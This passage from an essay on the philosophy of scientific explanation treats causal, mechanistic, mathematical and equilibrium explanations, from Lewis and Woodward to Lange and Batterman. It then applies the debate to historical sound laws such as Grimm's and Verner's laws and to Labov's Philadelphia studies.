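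We may still want to know why this plant survived rather than the one beside it. If it was really a matter of chance, nothing explains the difference. Lewis agrees, but he points out that we can still explain why the plant survived, because a chance event has causes and we can describe them. His account fits Herman's cancer better than Kitcher's account does. The atomic tests explain why Herman got cancer, but not why he got it when an equally exposed comrade didn't.

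Lewis finds little left to dispute with Railton except whether information about laws is itself part of an explanation, as Railton holds, or only helps us find out about causes. To settle this, we would have to judge whether someone who knew all the causes and none of the laws would have anything left to explain. Lewis doubts that intuitions about such a strange case are worth much.

### How a system works

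Salmon and Lewis mostly explain an event by what led to it, but biologists often want to know how something works. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver took up this question in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), and philosophers who followed them became known as the new mechanists. On their account, a mechanism consists of parts and activities, organized so that they regularly produce a certain change. One of their examples is how one nerve cell signals to another. An electrical pulse reaches the end of the first cell, and small sacs there release a chemical, which drifts across a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the second cell. The arrangement matters as much as the parts. If all the receptors were on the far side of the second cell, the signal would not get through.

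*Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) calls an explanation etiological if it describes what led to something, and constitutive if it describes how the parts of a system make it work. For example, kidneys keep the concentration of the blood steady. An etiological explanation of this describes how kidneys evolved and how they grow in an embryo, while a constitutive one describes what the filters and tubes inside a kidney are doing now.

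The distinction helps us tell when a regularity explains something and when it needs explaining itself. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law is $pV = nRT$, where $p$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $T$ the temperature and $R$ a constant. If the gas warms from 20°C to 60°C (293 to 333 kelvin) and the pressure hardly changes, its volume grows by about 14%. So the law helps explain why the balloon popped. But it can't explain why gases expand when heated, because it is a more precise statement of that fact. The explanation is that molecules move faster in a hotter gas and hit the rubber harder. Salmon denied that the gas law explained even the popping, since it leaves out the molecules that cause it. Siegel and Craver think he was right only about the expansion.

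They don't require a constitutive explanation to include every detail, but it must include something about the parts. Deciding which parts matter is harder. A part doesn't cause the whole in the ordinary sense, because the two aren't separate things. As Lewis noted, saying a sentence doesn't cause you to say its first half. Experiments can also mislead. If a brain region becomes active whenever people remember something, it may only be reacting to the regions that do the remembering. If patients lose a kind of memory after surgeons remove the region, the cause may be swelling next to the wound. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of a relevant part but have not agreed on one.

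### Interventions

Siegel and Craver rely on the theory of causation in James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). An intervention changes one variable alone, so any other changes result from that one. According to Woodward, $X$ is a cause of $Y$ if, in some circumstances, an intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. If we wipe the chalk off the ball, it will still roll into the pocket, but if we change the direction of the shot, it will probably miss, so the direction is a cause of the ball going in.

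Hempel had considered a similar idea and rejected it. The length of a pendulum seems to explain how long it takes to swing, but not the other way round, perhaps because we can change the length to control the timing. Hempel objected that we can also change the timing, by changing the length. Woodward's answer is that an intervention on the timing must not work by changing the length. Hempel's pendulum stayed in one place. If we took a 100-centimetre pendulum to the moon, where gravity is weaker, a full swing would take about 5 seconds instead of 2, but the pendulum's length would stay the same.

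For Woodward, a generalization explains only if it stays true under some interventions on the things it relates, though it need not hold under all of them. Suppose a spring stretches by 2 centimetres when we hang a 1-newton weight from it, by 4 centimetres with 2 newtons, and so on, until a very heavy weight ruins it. "This spring stretches 2 centimetres per newton" is hardly a law, since it is about one object and fails for heavy loads. But within its range it holds whichever weight we choose, so we can use it to work out how far the spring would have stretched with a different one. Woodward thinks a generalization explains because it lets us answer such questions. The generalization about the bald members of the Greenbury School Board doesn't, because appointing a man with a full head of hair to the board wouldn't make him go bald.

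This weakens the opposition between laws and causes. Hempel wanted laws partly because they support claims about what would have happened, and the generalization about the spring supports such claims without being a law. It also describes how a cause affects something. So when we deduce from it that the spring stretched by 4 centimetres, we explain the stretch by both a general principle and a cause. Similarly, in the ink example, you need to know roughly how tables and bottles respond to knocks. Hempel was right that this knowledge is general, but it needn't include any strict law, as Scriven rightly held.

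Woodward's theory also makes the line between laws and accidents less important, because a generalization can hold under a wider or narrower range of interventions. The gas law holds under a far wider range than the generalization about the spring, and the laws of mechanics hold under a wider range still.

Woodward defines interventions in terms of causes, so his theory can't clarify causation for someone who, like Hempel, finds the whole idea obscure. Woodward accepts this limitation. Scientists can still use causal relations they already know, such as a hair dryer's effect on a gas, to discover others.

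### Does every cause fall under a law?

Donald Davidson defended a looser version of Hempel's claim about causes and laws in *Causal Relations* (1967). He agreed that wherever there is a cause there is a law, but held that the law needn't use the speaker's words. In one of his examples, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's paper caused a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another paper on Wednesday. No law mentions page numbers, but the same two events can be described in other ways, perhaps in terms of pressures and forces, and a law may connect them under those descriptions. If so, you can know that your knee caused the spill without knowing which law applies.

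Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Causality and Determination* (1971) that causation doesn't require such a law. She held that an effect comes from its cause, which is different from the cause making it inevitable. We may know that a man caught a disease from a particular person without believing that everyone with the same contact would have caught it. We also see causes at work when things burn, scrape or push each other, and we don't need a law to recognize them. Some mechanists agree with her, but Siegel and Craver reply that her view has been of limited use in working out which factors are relevant to an explanation.

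Physics supports Anscombe's claim that a cause need not make its effect inevitable. A uranium nucleus decays by chance, like the electrons passing through the barrier in Kitcher's example. If we wired a Geiger counter to a bomb and the decay set it off, the uranium would have caused the explosion although nothing made it inevitable. So "same cause, same effect" can't be part of what every causal statement means. Davidson's view could still be right if some of the laws it relies on give only probabilities, as the laws of radioactive decay do.

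Hempel argues that to show a treatment cured a patient, doctors need similar results in similar patients, because otherwise the recovery could be a coincidence. But he himself distinguishes what a causal statement claims from what would support it. Results in other patients can be evidence about this patient even if the claim is only about this one. The success of physics makes it reasonable to think that there is a law behind every cause, but people don't seem to assert this whenever they say "because".

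### How much detail

Railton's ideal text includes everything, and for Lewis, which part to tell depends on the listener's interests. Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), looks for a way to choose that doesn't depend on the listener. He starts with a set of true premises, including laws, from which the event follows in a way that mirrors how its causes produced it. He then removes whatever the deduction doesn't need and makes the remaining premises as general as he can while the event still follows. He counts the facts that remain as the ones that made a difference to the event.

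Suppose a cannonball weighing exactly 10 kilograms breaks a window. The gravity of Mars slightly influenced the ball, but the window would have broken without it, so Strevens leaves it out of the explanation. He also leaves out the exact weight, because a ball of 9 or 11 kilograms would have broken the window too. The remaining explanation is that a heavy object hit thin glass at high speed. Strevens considers this better than an explanation that includes the exact weight, because the exact weight made no difference.

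The method needs a limit. "Either a cannonball hit the window or a loud enough note shattered it" is more general than "a cannonball hit it", and it still implies that the window broke. Strevens therefore requires the cases a premise covers to be causally alike. This is reasonable, but deciding which cases are alike takes judgement. Kitcher had a similar difficulty when he excluded the pattern based on shadows.

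Strevens can explain why scientists sometimes use premises they know to be false. Textbook derivations of Boyle's law often assume that gas molecules never collide, although they collide constantly. He argues that the assumption does no harm because the collisions make no difference to the law, and that making the assumption helps to show that they don't. Salmon, who wanted explanations to describe the actual processes, would have had to regard such a derivation as seriously incomplete.

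The listener may still matter more than Strevens allows. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) makes a similar complaint about interventionists, who recommend causal information because it is useful but leave practical considerations out of their definition of explanation. Someone who wants to clean the carpet needs to know what was in the ink, which made no difference to whether it spilled. But that person wants a different fact explained, for which Strevens's method would give a different answer. Likewise, if we want to know why the window broke into exactly these pieces, the exact weight of the cannonball probably matters.

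## The case for explanations that do not cite causes

Hilary Putnam, in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975), describes a board with two holes, a circle one inch across and a square with one-inch sides. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, we could explain this by calculating every possible motion of the particles in the peg and board as someone pushes them together. Putnam thinks this would be a terrible explanation, if it is one at all. A better explanation is that the board and peg are rigid and the peg is too wide for the round hole. If the peg's sides are 15/16 of an inch, its diagonal is about 1.33 inches. This explanation holds whether the peg is wood or steel.

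The example shows that leaving out causal details can improve an explanation, but not that an explanation can do without causes. Lewis mentions Putnam's peg as a case of telling people more than they can take in. Strevens would drop the particles because their exact behaviour makes no difference. Lange (2013) defends non-causal explanations, but even he classes the explanation by shape as causal in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*. From the shape, we learn that the peg has some properties that will make it stick, but not which ones. He thinks a non-causal explanation needs a stronger fact, one that would hold whatever causes were at work.

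### Strawberries and bridges

Most uses of mathematics in science don't meet this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of explaining why Halley's comet has a 75-year orbit, where scientists use mathematics to keep track of causes.

Lange contrasts such cases with a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by 3. With 24 strawberries she would have succeeded, so on Woodward's theory the number of strawberries is a cause of her failure. Lange accepts this, but he thinks the number explains her failure by making success mathematically impossible, and that it would do so even if it were not a cause. Arithmetic also applies to things that have no causal influence, so nobody could sort 23 of Salmon's spots of light into three equal groups either.

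Another of his examples is the town of Königsberg, which in 1735 had seven bridges connecting four areas of land. Nobody managed to cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk. Whenever you enter an area partway through such a walk, you also have to leave it, which uses two bridges. So every area must have an even number of bridges, except perhaps the ones where you start and finish. In Königsberg, one area had five bridges and the others had three each, so all four had an odd number.

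One could object that these explanations rely on causal facts, such as that bridges don't vanish when people walk over other bridges and that strawberries don't multiply when a mother hands them out. Lange replies that the questions already assume these facts. If a bridge collapsed during a walk, the walk would no longer count as an attempt to cross that arrangement of bridges.

He is stricter about cicadas, some of which emerge at intervals of a prime number of years. Biologists have suggested that this helps them avoid predators with regular cycles. A cicada with a 12-year cycle could meet a predator with a 4-year cycle every time it emerged, while one with a 13-year cycle would meet it only every 52 years. The explanation of why cicadas evolved prime cycles is causal, because it describes natural selection. The mathematical explanation covers only the narrower fact that prime cycles coincide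 with predators' cycles less often.

### Running the arguments backwards

Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, argue that such examples have the same problem as the flagpole. If Mary shared her strawberries equally among her three children, we can deduce that she didn't have 23, since 23 is not divisible by 3. But the equal shares don't explain why she didn't have 23. Similarly, if Marta had crossed every bridge in Königsberg exactly once, we could deduce that no more than two areas had an odd number of bridges. Her walk would be evidence about the town's layout, but what the town's builders did would explain it.

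Lange's view that more necessary facts explain less necessary ones doesn't help here, because the same mathematical fact appears in both directions. According to *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020), he replies that the other facts in the explanation must be part of the task or arrangement we are asking about. Having 23 strawberries is part of the mother's task, but Mary's equal shares are not part of the arrangement when we ask why she had the number she did.

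Craver and Povich expected this reply and answered that we can put almost anything into a question. We could ask why Mary did not have 23 strawberries, given that she shared them equally among three children. We could even turn the flagpole example into a mathematical explanation. If the question includes the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, only trigonometry is left to explain the length of the shadow.

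This seems to me the most damaging objection to the idea that mathematics is the whole explanation. To know what explains what, we need to know that the pile of strawberries produces the shares. But the mathematics still shows that the mother was bound to fail, which a description of causes leaves out. We could watch her fail a hundred times, and follow every strawberry from her hand to a plate, without realizing that she could not succeed.

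### Constraints on causes

Lange (2023), in *Explanations by Constraint*, applies a similar idea to physics. A constraint is a principle that limits which causes there could have been, and it would hold even if the ordinary causal laws were different. Many physicists treat the conservation of energy this way. Suppose an isolated system has the same total energy as it had an hour ago. We could try to explain this by showing that gravity conserves energy, that electromagnetism does too, and so on for every force in the system. If conservation is a constraint, this explanation gives the wrong reason, even though each of its claims is true. It makes it look like a coincidence that all the forces conserve energy, and it suggests that another kind of force might have changed the total. On Lange's view, any additional force would have had to conserve energy as well. So the constraint explains why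 each force conserves energy, rather than the other way around.

A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the weight of another, shows the difference in more detail. Suppose both swing in the same vertical plane. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the angles of the upper and lower rods from the vertical, $L$ and $K$ their lengths, $m$ and $M$ the upper and lower weights' masses, and $g$ the strength of gravity. The potential energy is

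$$
U(\alpha,\beta) = -mgL\cos\alpha - Mg(L\cos\alpha + K\cos\beta).
$$

The pendulum can stay at rest wherever a small change in either angle leaves $U$ unchanged to first order. This requires $\sin\alpha = \sin\beta = 0$, so each rod must point straight up or straight down, which gives four positions. Lange counts this as a causal explanation because it describes how gravity acts on the weights.

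He also gives an explanation that doesn't use the formula. Each angle runs around a circle, so the possible positions form a surface shaped like a ring doughnut. We can treat the energy at each position as a height. On a doughnut, the number of peaks plus the number of hollows equals the number of passes between them, leaving aside special cases where some of these merge. There must be at least one peak and one hollow, so there are at least two passes. The pendulum can rest at all four places. The same argument works if we add springs or use lopsided weights, although the resting positions may move. If we calculated the forces separately for two very different double pendulums, it would look like a coincidence that both had at least four resting positions.

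This argument does use a law of nature, Newton's second law, to infer that a part at rest stays at rest when the forces on it cancel out. Lange doesn't think that makes the argument causal, because the law applies to every possible force and doesn't specify which forces exist.

### Stable sets

Lange explains what makes a constraint more necessary than an ordinary law by asking what would still have been true if things had been different. He considers sets of truths that include everything that follows logically from their members. Such a set is stable if all its members would still have been true under any supposition logically consistent with all of them.

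For example, there may be so many cats on your street today that you can't walk down it without passing one. The truths about where the cats are don't form a stable set, because a loud noise would have scattered them. According to Lange, the laws of nature do form a stable set, because they would still have held if there had been a noise, more cats, or no street. A set that includes an accidental truth is never stable unless it includes every truth.

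Of any two stable sets, one must contain the other. Suppose instead that set $A$ contained a truth $a$ that was missing from $B$, and $B$ contained a truth $b$ that was missing from $A$. Now suppose that at least one of $a$ and $b$ had been false. This is consistent with $A$, because $b$ could be the false one, so $a$ would still have been true, since $A$ is stable. By the same reasoning, $b$ would still have been true. But this contradicts the supposition that at least one of them was false.

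Stable sets therefore fit inside one another. One contains all the laws, including the laws of particular forces. Inside it there may be a set that contains the conservation laws and Newton's second law but no force laws, and inside that a set that contains only mathematical truths. A smaller set is consistent with more suppositions, and its members must remain true under all of them. In this sense arithmetic is more necessary than the conservation of energy, which is more necessary than the law of gravity. A constraint is a member of a stable set that leaves out some of the laws. Lange thinks linguistics has constraints too, such as the rule that speakers can't undo a complete merger of two sounds.

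Critics ask how anyone could know what would have held under different laws, since nobody can change the laws and look. Lange points out that physicists reason about such cases. In 1917 Paul Ehrenfest showed that if gravity had weakened with the cube of distance rather than the square, the planets would eventually have hit the sun or escaped from it. His calculation assumes that Newton's second law would still have held. However, Ehrenfest had to keep some laws fixed to calculate anything, so his assumption is weak evidence that those laws would still have held.

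The discovery of the neutrino is better evidence. Around 1930, energy seemed to go missing when certain nuclei decayed. Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unknown particle was carrying it away, and experimenters detected the particle in 1956. So relying on conservation of energy worked even for a process that physicists didn't yet understand. But that process was real, and no experiment can test whether energy would be conserved under forces that don't exist.

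The same difficulty affects the question of why energy is conserved. Lange thinks it may be because the laws treat all moments alike. Emmy Noether proved that, in a broad class of theories, this symmetry and the conservation of energy imply each other, so we can't tell from her proof which explains which. Lange gives priority to the symmetry because he thinks it would have held even if energy had not been conserved. David Albert holds that the actual fundamental laws explain conservation. If he is right, going through the forces one by one may not misstate the reason.

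### Equilibrium explanations

Coffee left in an office for hours ends up at room temperature, however hot it was at first. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* uses this as an everyday example of an equilibrium explanation, which shows that a system would reach the same end state from many starting points and by many routes.

In *Equilibrium explanation* (1983), Sober argued that equilibrium explanations are not causal. His main example is R. A. Fisher's explanation of why there are about as many adult men as women. In *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, Sober traces a simple version of the argument to Carl Düsing in 1884. The argument depends on every child having one father and one mother.

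Suppose a generation has 40 males and 60 females, who will have 120 children between them. The males will average three children each and the females two. A parent with four sons can expect 12 grandchildren, while a parent with four daughters can expect eight. It doesn't matter if a few males father most of the children, because the average is the same. If a tendency to have sons is inherited, it will spread until females no longer outnumber males. If males come to outnumber females, parents who have daughters gain the advantage. With 50 of each, sons and daughters both average 2.4 children, so parents do equally well with either.

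Fisher added that sons and daughters may not cost the same to raise. If a son costs twice as much, a parent could raise two daughters instead, so having sons pays only if each son produces at least twice as many children as a daughter does. That happens when there are half as many males as females. In general, with $m$ males and $f$ females at the end of parental care, and average costs $c_m$ and $c_f$, the population settles where

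$$
m c_m = f c_f.
$$

So parents as a whole invest equally in the two sexes, and the numbers are equal only if the costs are.

Sober held that a causal explanation would describe an earlier state of the population and the forces that moved it to its present one. Fisher's argument doesn't specify the sex ratio in the year 1000, and it would work for any ratio with some of each sex. Pendergraft notes in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* that for Sober this is a matter of degree. Some systems reach an end state only from a narrow range of starting points, so explaining that state requires knowing more about where they started.

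But the starting point isn't the only possible cause. If we made sons take more resources to raise, the population would settle at a different ratio, so on Woodward's theory the amount of resources each sex needs is a cause of the ratio. Fisher's argument cites this amount, just as the explanation of the coffee cites the temperature of the room. Fisher's argument leaves out how the population reached its final ratio but includes some of what determined that ratio.

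Optimality models explain a trait by showing that it is the best available under certain trade-offs. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that many of them are too idealized to represent the actual causes accurately. Strevens could reply, as he did about colliding gas molecules, that the false assumptions concern only things that make no difference, but this has to be checked for each model.

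### Information about causal histories

Lewis has a more general reply to cases like these, including one that Peter Railton suggested to him. A star stops collapsing because there is no more compressed state it can enter without violating the exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from being in the same state. As Lewis describes it, nothing pushes back against the collapse, so the explanation appears to cite no cause. He answers that the explanation still gives us information about the causal history of the stopping, because we learn that it had no causes except those of the collapse.

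Skow develops this idea in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?*. Suppose that only Huey, Dewey and Louie could have thrown the rock that broke a window. Learning that Dewey didn't throw it gives us part of a causal explanation, although it doesn't identify the cause. Skow counts information as causal if it narrows down the possible causal histories or shows what it would have taken for something else to happen.

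*There May Yet Be Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)* objects that this is too permissive. Lange makes a related point about the strawberries. He grants that the fact that 23 is not divisible by three tells us something about causes, because it implies that no causal process divides 23 whole things into three equal groups. But every fact tells us something about causes. For example, the fact that the cat is on the mat tells us that nothing has happened as a result of its being elsewhere. Lange thinks it matters whether a fact explains because it gives such information, and the fact about 23 would explain the mother's failure even if it told us nothing about causes in particular.

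Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, offers a different defence. If you drop a rock from one metre, it hits the ground at about 4.4 metres per second. Skow says the reason it landed at that speed is that you dropped it from that height. The law relating height to speed explains why the height is a reason, but the law isn't a reason why the rock landed at that speed. To show that a fact can explain why something is a reason without being a reason too, he imagines that Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches it. The window is intact because Joan caught the rock. Jill's throw explains why the catch is a reason, but nobody would say that the window is intact because Jill threw a rock.

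On this view, the sex ratio in Fisher's case is even because past populations always had some of each sex, and Fisher's argument explains why that was enough. Likewise, the mother failed because she had 23 strawberries and three children, and arithmetic explains why those numbers led to failure. This saves the claim that events happen because of their causes, but the arithmetic still explains something without citing a cause. The remaining dispute is whether the arithmetic is part of the answer to "why did she fail?" or answers a follow-up question. Hempel and Scriven had a similar disagreement about whether a law was part of explaining the spilled ink.

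### Universality

In some cases physicists can show why most of the causal details don't matter. Water is normally much denser than steam, but if we raise the temperature and pressure together, the two densities get closer. At water's critical point, about 374°C and 218 times atmospheric pressure, the difference disappears. Just below the critical temperature $T_c$, the densities of liquid and vapour at temperature $T$ follow the rule

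$$
\rho_{\text{liquid}} - \rho_{\text{vapour}} \propto (T_c - T)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.326.
$$

Getting eight times closer to the critical temperature therefore roughly halves the difference. Carbon dioxide has a much lower critical temperature, about 31°C, but the same $\beta$. Some magnets also lose their magnetization with this exponent as they warm up. Physicists call this agreement between different materials universality.

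In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), Robert Batterman distinguishes why one fluid behaves as it does from why such different fluids behave alike. A complete account of water molecules might explain the behavior of water. But a separate account for every fluid would make their similar behavior look like a coincidence, as with the two double pendulums.

Physicists answer the second question with a method called renormalization. Near the critical point, patches of higher and lower density appear at every scale, up to sizes far larger than a molecule. Physicists replace small groups of molecules with averages, rescale the result to compare it with the original, and repeat. Each round removes some detail about how the molecules interact, and the descriptions of different fluids converge. The value of $\beta$ depends only on the few features that remain, such as the number of dimensions. In two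 dimensions, it would be 1/8.

Batterman has said that a "systematic throwing away of various causal and physical details" makes explanations non-causal. Lange disagrees, because causal explanations leave out details too. We can say that boiling water cracked a flask without knowing which molecule started the crack. Batterman's best answer is that renormalization also shows why the details it leaves out make no difference, whereas Strevens's method removes such details without explaining why they are irrelevant. Still, one of the features that renormalization keeps is how quickly the forces between molecules weaken with distance. If they weakened slowly enough, $\beta$ would be 1/2, so even this explanation depends on a fact about causes.

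## Sound laws in the history of languages

Nineteenth-century linguists also thought they had found laws. In *Morphologische Untersuchungen auf dem Gebiete der indogermanischen Sprachen* (1878), Osthoff and Brugmann claimed that sound changes, so far as they happen mechanically, follow laws that have no exceptions. Both belonged to a group of young linguists in Leipzig who became known as the neogrammarians. On this view, if the speakers of a dialect start to pronounce a sound differently, they do so in every word where it has the same surroundings.

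They never appealed to physics, although the words "law" and "mechanical" suggest that they were copying it. They complained that earlier linguists had studied languages and neglected the people who speak them, and they wanted to add psychology to the study of the speech organs. They expected regularity partly because speakers of living dialects pronounce sounds much more consistently than old texts suggest. They also thought that a linguist who accepts exceptions without giving a reason can defend almost any account of a word's origin.

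### Grimm's law and Verner's law

The neogrammarians owed much of their confidence to the history of the Germanic languages, which include English, German and Gothic. These descend from the same lost language as Latin, Greek and Sanskrit, which linguists call Proto-Indo-European. Jacob Grimm, building on work by Rasmus Rask, described how the Germanic consonants had changed. The textbook chapter *Sound change* gives Grimm's law in three parts:

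- p, t and k became f, þ and h, where þ is the th in "thin".
- b, d and g became p, t and k.
- bh, dh and gh, which ended in a puff of breath, became b, d and g or similar sounds.

So Latin *tres* corresponds to English "three", and *decem* to "ten". But t did not always become þ. Latin *frater* corresponds to Gothic *broþar* ("brother"), as the law predicts, while *pater* corresponds to Gothic *fadar* ("father"), which has a d. (The th in English "father" developed from d much later.)

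Wilhelm Scherer had suggested that the exceptions were words people used often. In *An Exception to the First Sound Shift*, Verner doubted that people had used the word for "father" more often than the word for "brother". He also found the same alternation between forms of a single verb, where Scherer's idea would imply that people said "beaten" more often than "beat". He ruled out every difference between those verb forms in Proto-Indo-European except the accent. Sanskrit kept the old accent, which falls on the first syllable of *bhrā́tar-* ("brother") and the second of *pitár-* ("father").

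According to Verner's law, þ, f, h and s became voiced inside a word, between voiced sounds, unless the accent was on the syllable just before them. A voiced sound is one made with vibrating vocal cords. Voicing turns þ into ð, the th in "this", and s into z. *Sound change* derives the Old English words like this:

| Stage | "father" | "brother" |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-Indo-European | pətḗr | bhrā́tēr |
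| Grimm's law | faþér | bróþer |
| Verner's law | faðér | no change |
| Accent moves to the first syllable | fáðer | bróþer |
| Old English | fæder | brōþor |

The steps only work in this order. If the accent had moved first, it would have come just before the þ in both words, and the Old English for "father" would have been *fæþer*. The law also covers many words besides kinship terms. English still has a trace of it in "was" and "were", because the old s in "were" became z and then r.

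As an argument in Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive model, the case of the two Gothic words looks like this:

- **Conditions:** The ancestors of both words had a t between voiced sounds. The accent came just before the t in "brother" and after it in "father".
- **Laws:** Grimm's law, then Verner's law, then a change of ð to d in words like this one.
- **Explanandum:** Gothic has þ in *broþar* and d in *fadar*.

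This explains why the two words differ. The Sanskrit accent is only evidence of the older accent, because Sanskrit speakers had no influence on how Goths said "father". The older accent explains both the Sanskrit accent and the Gothic consonant, much as a fall in air pressure explains both the barometer reading and the storm. Lightfoot's *Types of explanation in history* (2013) gives such laws a major role in explaining how Gothic developed.

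But the argument doesn't explain why Germanic speakers began changing their consonants, or why the accent mattered. Verner thought that people pushed out more air in accented syllables, which kept the vocal cords apart and the consonant voiceless. *Sound change* still treats the role of the accent as an open question. So linguists accepted Verner's law without agreeing on its cause.

### Laws for one language and one period

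Grimm's law applied to one group of speakers for a limited time. Otherwise it would have applied to its own results, turning dh into d, then t, then þ, and English "deed" into "teet" and then "theeth". The unchanged p and d in "pound" show that the change had ended by the time Germanic speakers borrowed the word from Latin *pondus*. Galileo's law of falling bodies also refers to a particular object, the Earth, but it still holds.

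A law should also hold in cases that could have arisen but didn't. If Germanic speakers had borrowed *pondus* before the change, they would presumably have come to say something like "funt". We can't make a similar inference about a new member of the Greenbury School Board. But our confidence in "funt" depends on how the change happened. If people began to pronounce p and d differently in general, they would have done so in a new word too. But if they changed each word separately, Grimm's law would be true of the words they changed and would tell us much less about a new one. So to know whether Grimm's law is a law or only a summary, we have to know whether speakers were changing sounds or individual words.

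Armenian and some southern Bantu languages went through similar changes, and some people in Liverpool now pronounce the end of "lock" like the end of Scottish "loch". This suggests that speakers everywhere tend to change such sounds in similar ways, but nobody has found a law for predicting when they will.

### Schuchardt's criticism and the neogrammarians' defence

Hugo Schuchardt attacked the neogrammarians in *Über die Lautgesetze* (1885). He wrote that "rarely used words drag behind; very frequently used ones hurry ahead," in a translation quoted by the blog hellog (2012). He based his argument on the variability of speech and the mental side of sound change, as *Hots-aldaketaren inguruan* (2018) explains.

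He also thought that new pronunciations spread outwards like waves and weaken with distance, so neighbouring dialects may have no sharp boundary between them, according to the publisher's description of a joint reissue of Schmidt and Schuchardt. Without a clear boundary, it isn't clear whose speech a sound law covers. This is a problem for Osthoff and Brugmann, who said that a change goes in the same direction for all members of a community unless the community splits into dialects.

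The neogrammarians explained exceptions to their sound laws in several ways. Some words were borrowings, like "pound". Speakers had remodelled others by analogy with different words, as when English speakers replaced "kine" with "cows" to match "pigs" and "horses". Osthoff and Brugmann said they would appeal to analogy only when the sound laws could not explain a form. They also excluded from the laws some changes that depend on the particular word, such as certain swaps of two sounds. Old English *þrittig* became "thirty" through a swap of this kind.

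With so many ways to explain apparent exceptions, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the thesis. It starts to look like the claim that an overloaded thread will break unless something prevents it. The phrase "so far as they happen mechanically" could even make the thesis true by definition, if linguists call a change mechanical only when it turns out to be regular.

In practice, excuses for exceptions to a sound law can fail, because they need evidence. To call "pound" a borrowing, a linguist needs a suitable Latin word and a time when the two peoples were in contact. Gothic verbs lack the alternation that Verner's law predicts. Verner attributed this to analogy, and could point to five related languages whose verbs still had the alternation. The word for "fourth" was harder to explain, because the Sanskrit accent predicted d and Germanic had þ. Verner guessed that the accent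 had been elsewhere in Germanic, and cited as evidence Lithuanian and Russian words in which it comes just before the t.

The defence is less convincing when a linguist invents a new law to cover a few exceptions. *Trimming Phonetic Alignments Improves the Inference of Sound Correspondence Patterns* (2023) reports that most scholars accept two or three examples as enough to call a correspondence regular. A passage that MIT OpenCourseWare credits to Hermann Paul (1880) requires a linguist who says that one sound split into two to name a purely phonetic cause. This requirement helps, but a word has many phonetic features, and it may not be hard to find one that three examples share.

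The thesis has still been useful as a rule of research, though that doesn't show it is true. When Verner saw how many exceptions there were, he concluded that there had to be a rule for them, and he found it. Some linguists still work this way. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Law and Order* defends strictly "blind" sound laws against apparent exceptions in Sanskrit and its relatives.

### Watching sounds change in Philadelphia

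To find out whether people change sounds or words, linguists had to study changes still in progress. William Labov did this in Philadelphia, and in 1981 he proposed that the neogrammarians and their critics were right about different kinds of change. In a regular change, speakers gradually shift one feature of a sound, such as how high the tongue is. In lexical diffusion, they replace one sound with another, word by word. In the traditional Philadelphia accent, for example, "mad", "bad" and "glad" have a different vowel from "sad".

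In *Words floating on the surface of sound change*, Labov (2012) tested the regularity of sound change with 28,026 measurements of the vowel in words like "made" and "pain", which Philadelphians had been pronouncing higher and higher in the mouth. The neighbouring consonants strongly affected its pronunciation. He detected no effect from how common a word was, since chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the one he measured about 75% of the time. In *The Regularity of Regular Sound Change*, Labov (2020) presents this vowel as a prototype of regular change.

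But seven of the eleven words he tested differed significantly from the values predicted from their sounds and speakers. On his scale, "name" was 50 units ahead and "same" was 96 units behind. The vowel rose by about 4 units for each year later that a speaker was born, so the gap between these two rhyming words equaled more than 30 years of change. The results count against Schuchardt's claim about common words, at least for this vowel, and also against a law with no exceptions. Labov concludes that communities can add differences between single words on top of a regular change.

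Another Philadelphia change was regular at first but then began to spread word by word. Speakers raised the vowel of "write", which comes before a voiceless consonant, but not the vowel of "ride". Americans pronounce the t in "writer" as a quick voiced tap, so "writer" and "rider" came to differ mainly in their vowels, and listeners could no longer hear the voiceless consonant that had caused the difference. Some people then began to use the raised vowel in "spider" and "Snyder", which never had a voiceless consonant after that vowel. The vowel of "Snyder" was higher than average in 15 of 20 recordings from speakers born after 1950, but in only 13 of 37 from older speakers.

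The evidence fits Schuchardt's view better for changes that make words easier to say. Kapatsinski (2023), in *Lexical frequency and diffusion*, reviews many studies in which these changes affected common words first, though he lists Labov's result among the exceptions. For example, English speakers have dropped the middle vowel of "every", weaken it in "memory", and are less likely to weaken it in the rare word "mammary". The simplest explanation is that people use common words more in fast, casual speech.

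Kapatsinski uses a small model to show how this could drive a change. Each generation learns how often the previous one used the easier pronunciation, and uses it somewhat more in common words. Suppose the odds of the easier pronunciation are always 7.4 times as high in a common word as in a rare one. Early in the change, people might use it 0.7% of the time in the rare word and 4.7% in the common one. Halfway through, they would use it 27% and 73% of the time, and near the end 95% and 99%. So two words can change at quite different times and still look alike before and after. We know Grimm's law only from its results, which would look regular whether or not common words had changed first.

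### Lass's argument against explaining change

Roger Lass argued in *On Explaining Language Change* (1980) that linguists cannot explain changes by deducing them from laws, because they have no suitable laws. Under such a law, a language in a certain state would have to change in a certain way. But a language can always stay as it is, and related languages often start from the same state and develop differently. For example, English speakers lost the nasal consonant in "five", while German speakers kept it in *fünf*.

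Lass didn't think that weaker laws would help. If most languages in a certain state lose a sound, this doesn't tell us why English lost it when German, in the same state, did not. He was also sceptical of functional explanations, such as the claim that speakers change a word to avoid confusing it with another. Linguists give these explanations after the fact, and in many other cases speakers put up with the confusion. In the southern United States, many people pronounce "pen" and "pin" the same and have to say "writing pen" when the difference matters.

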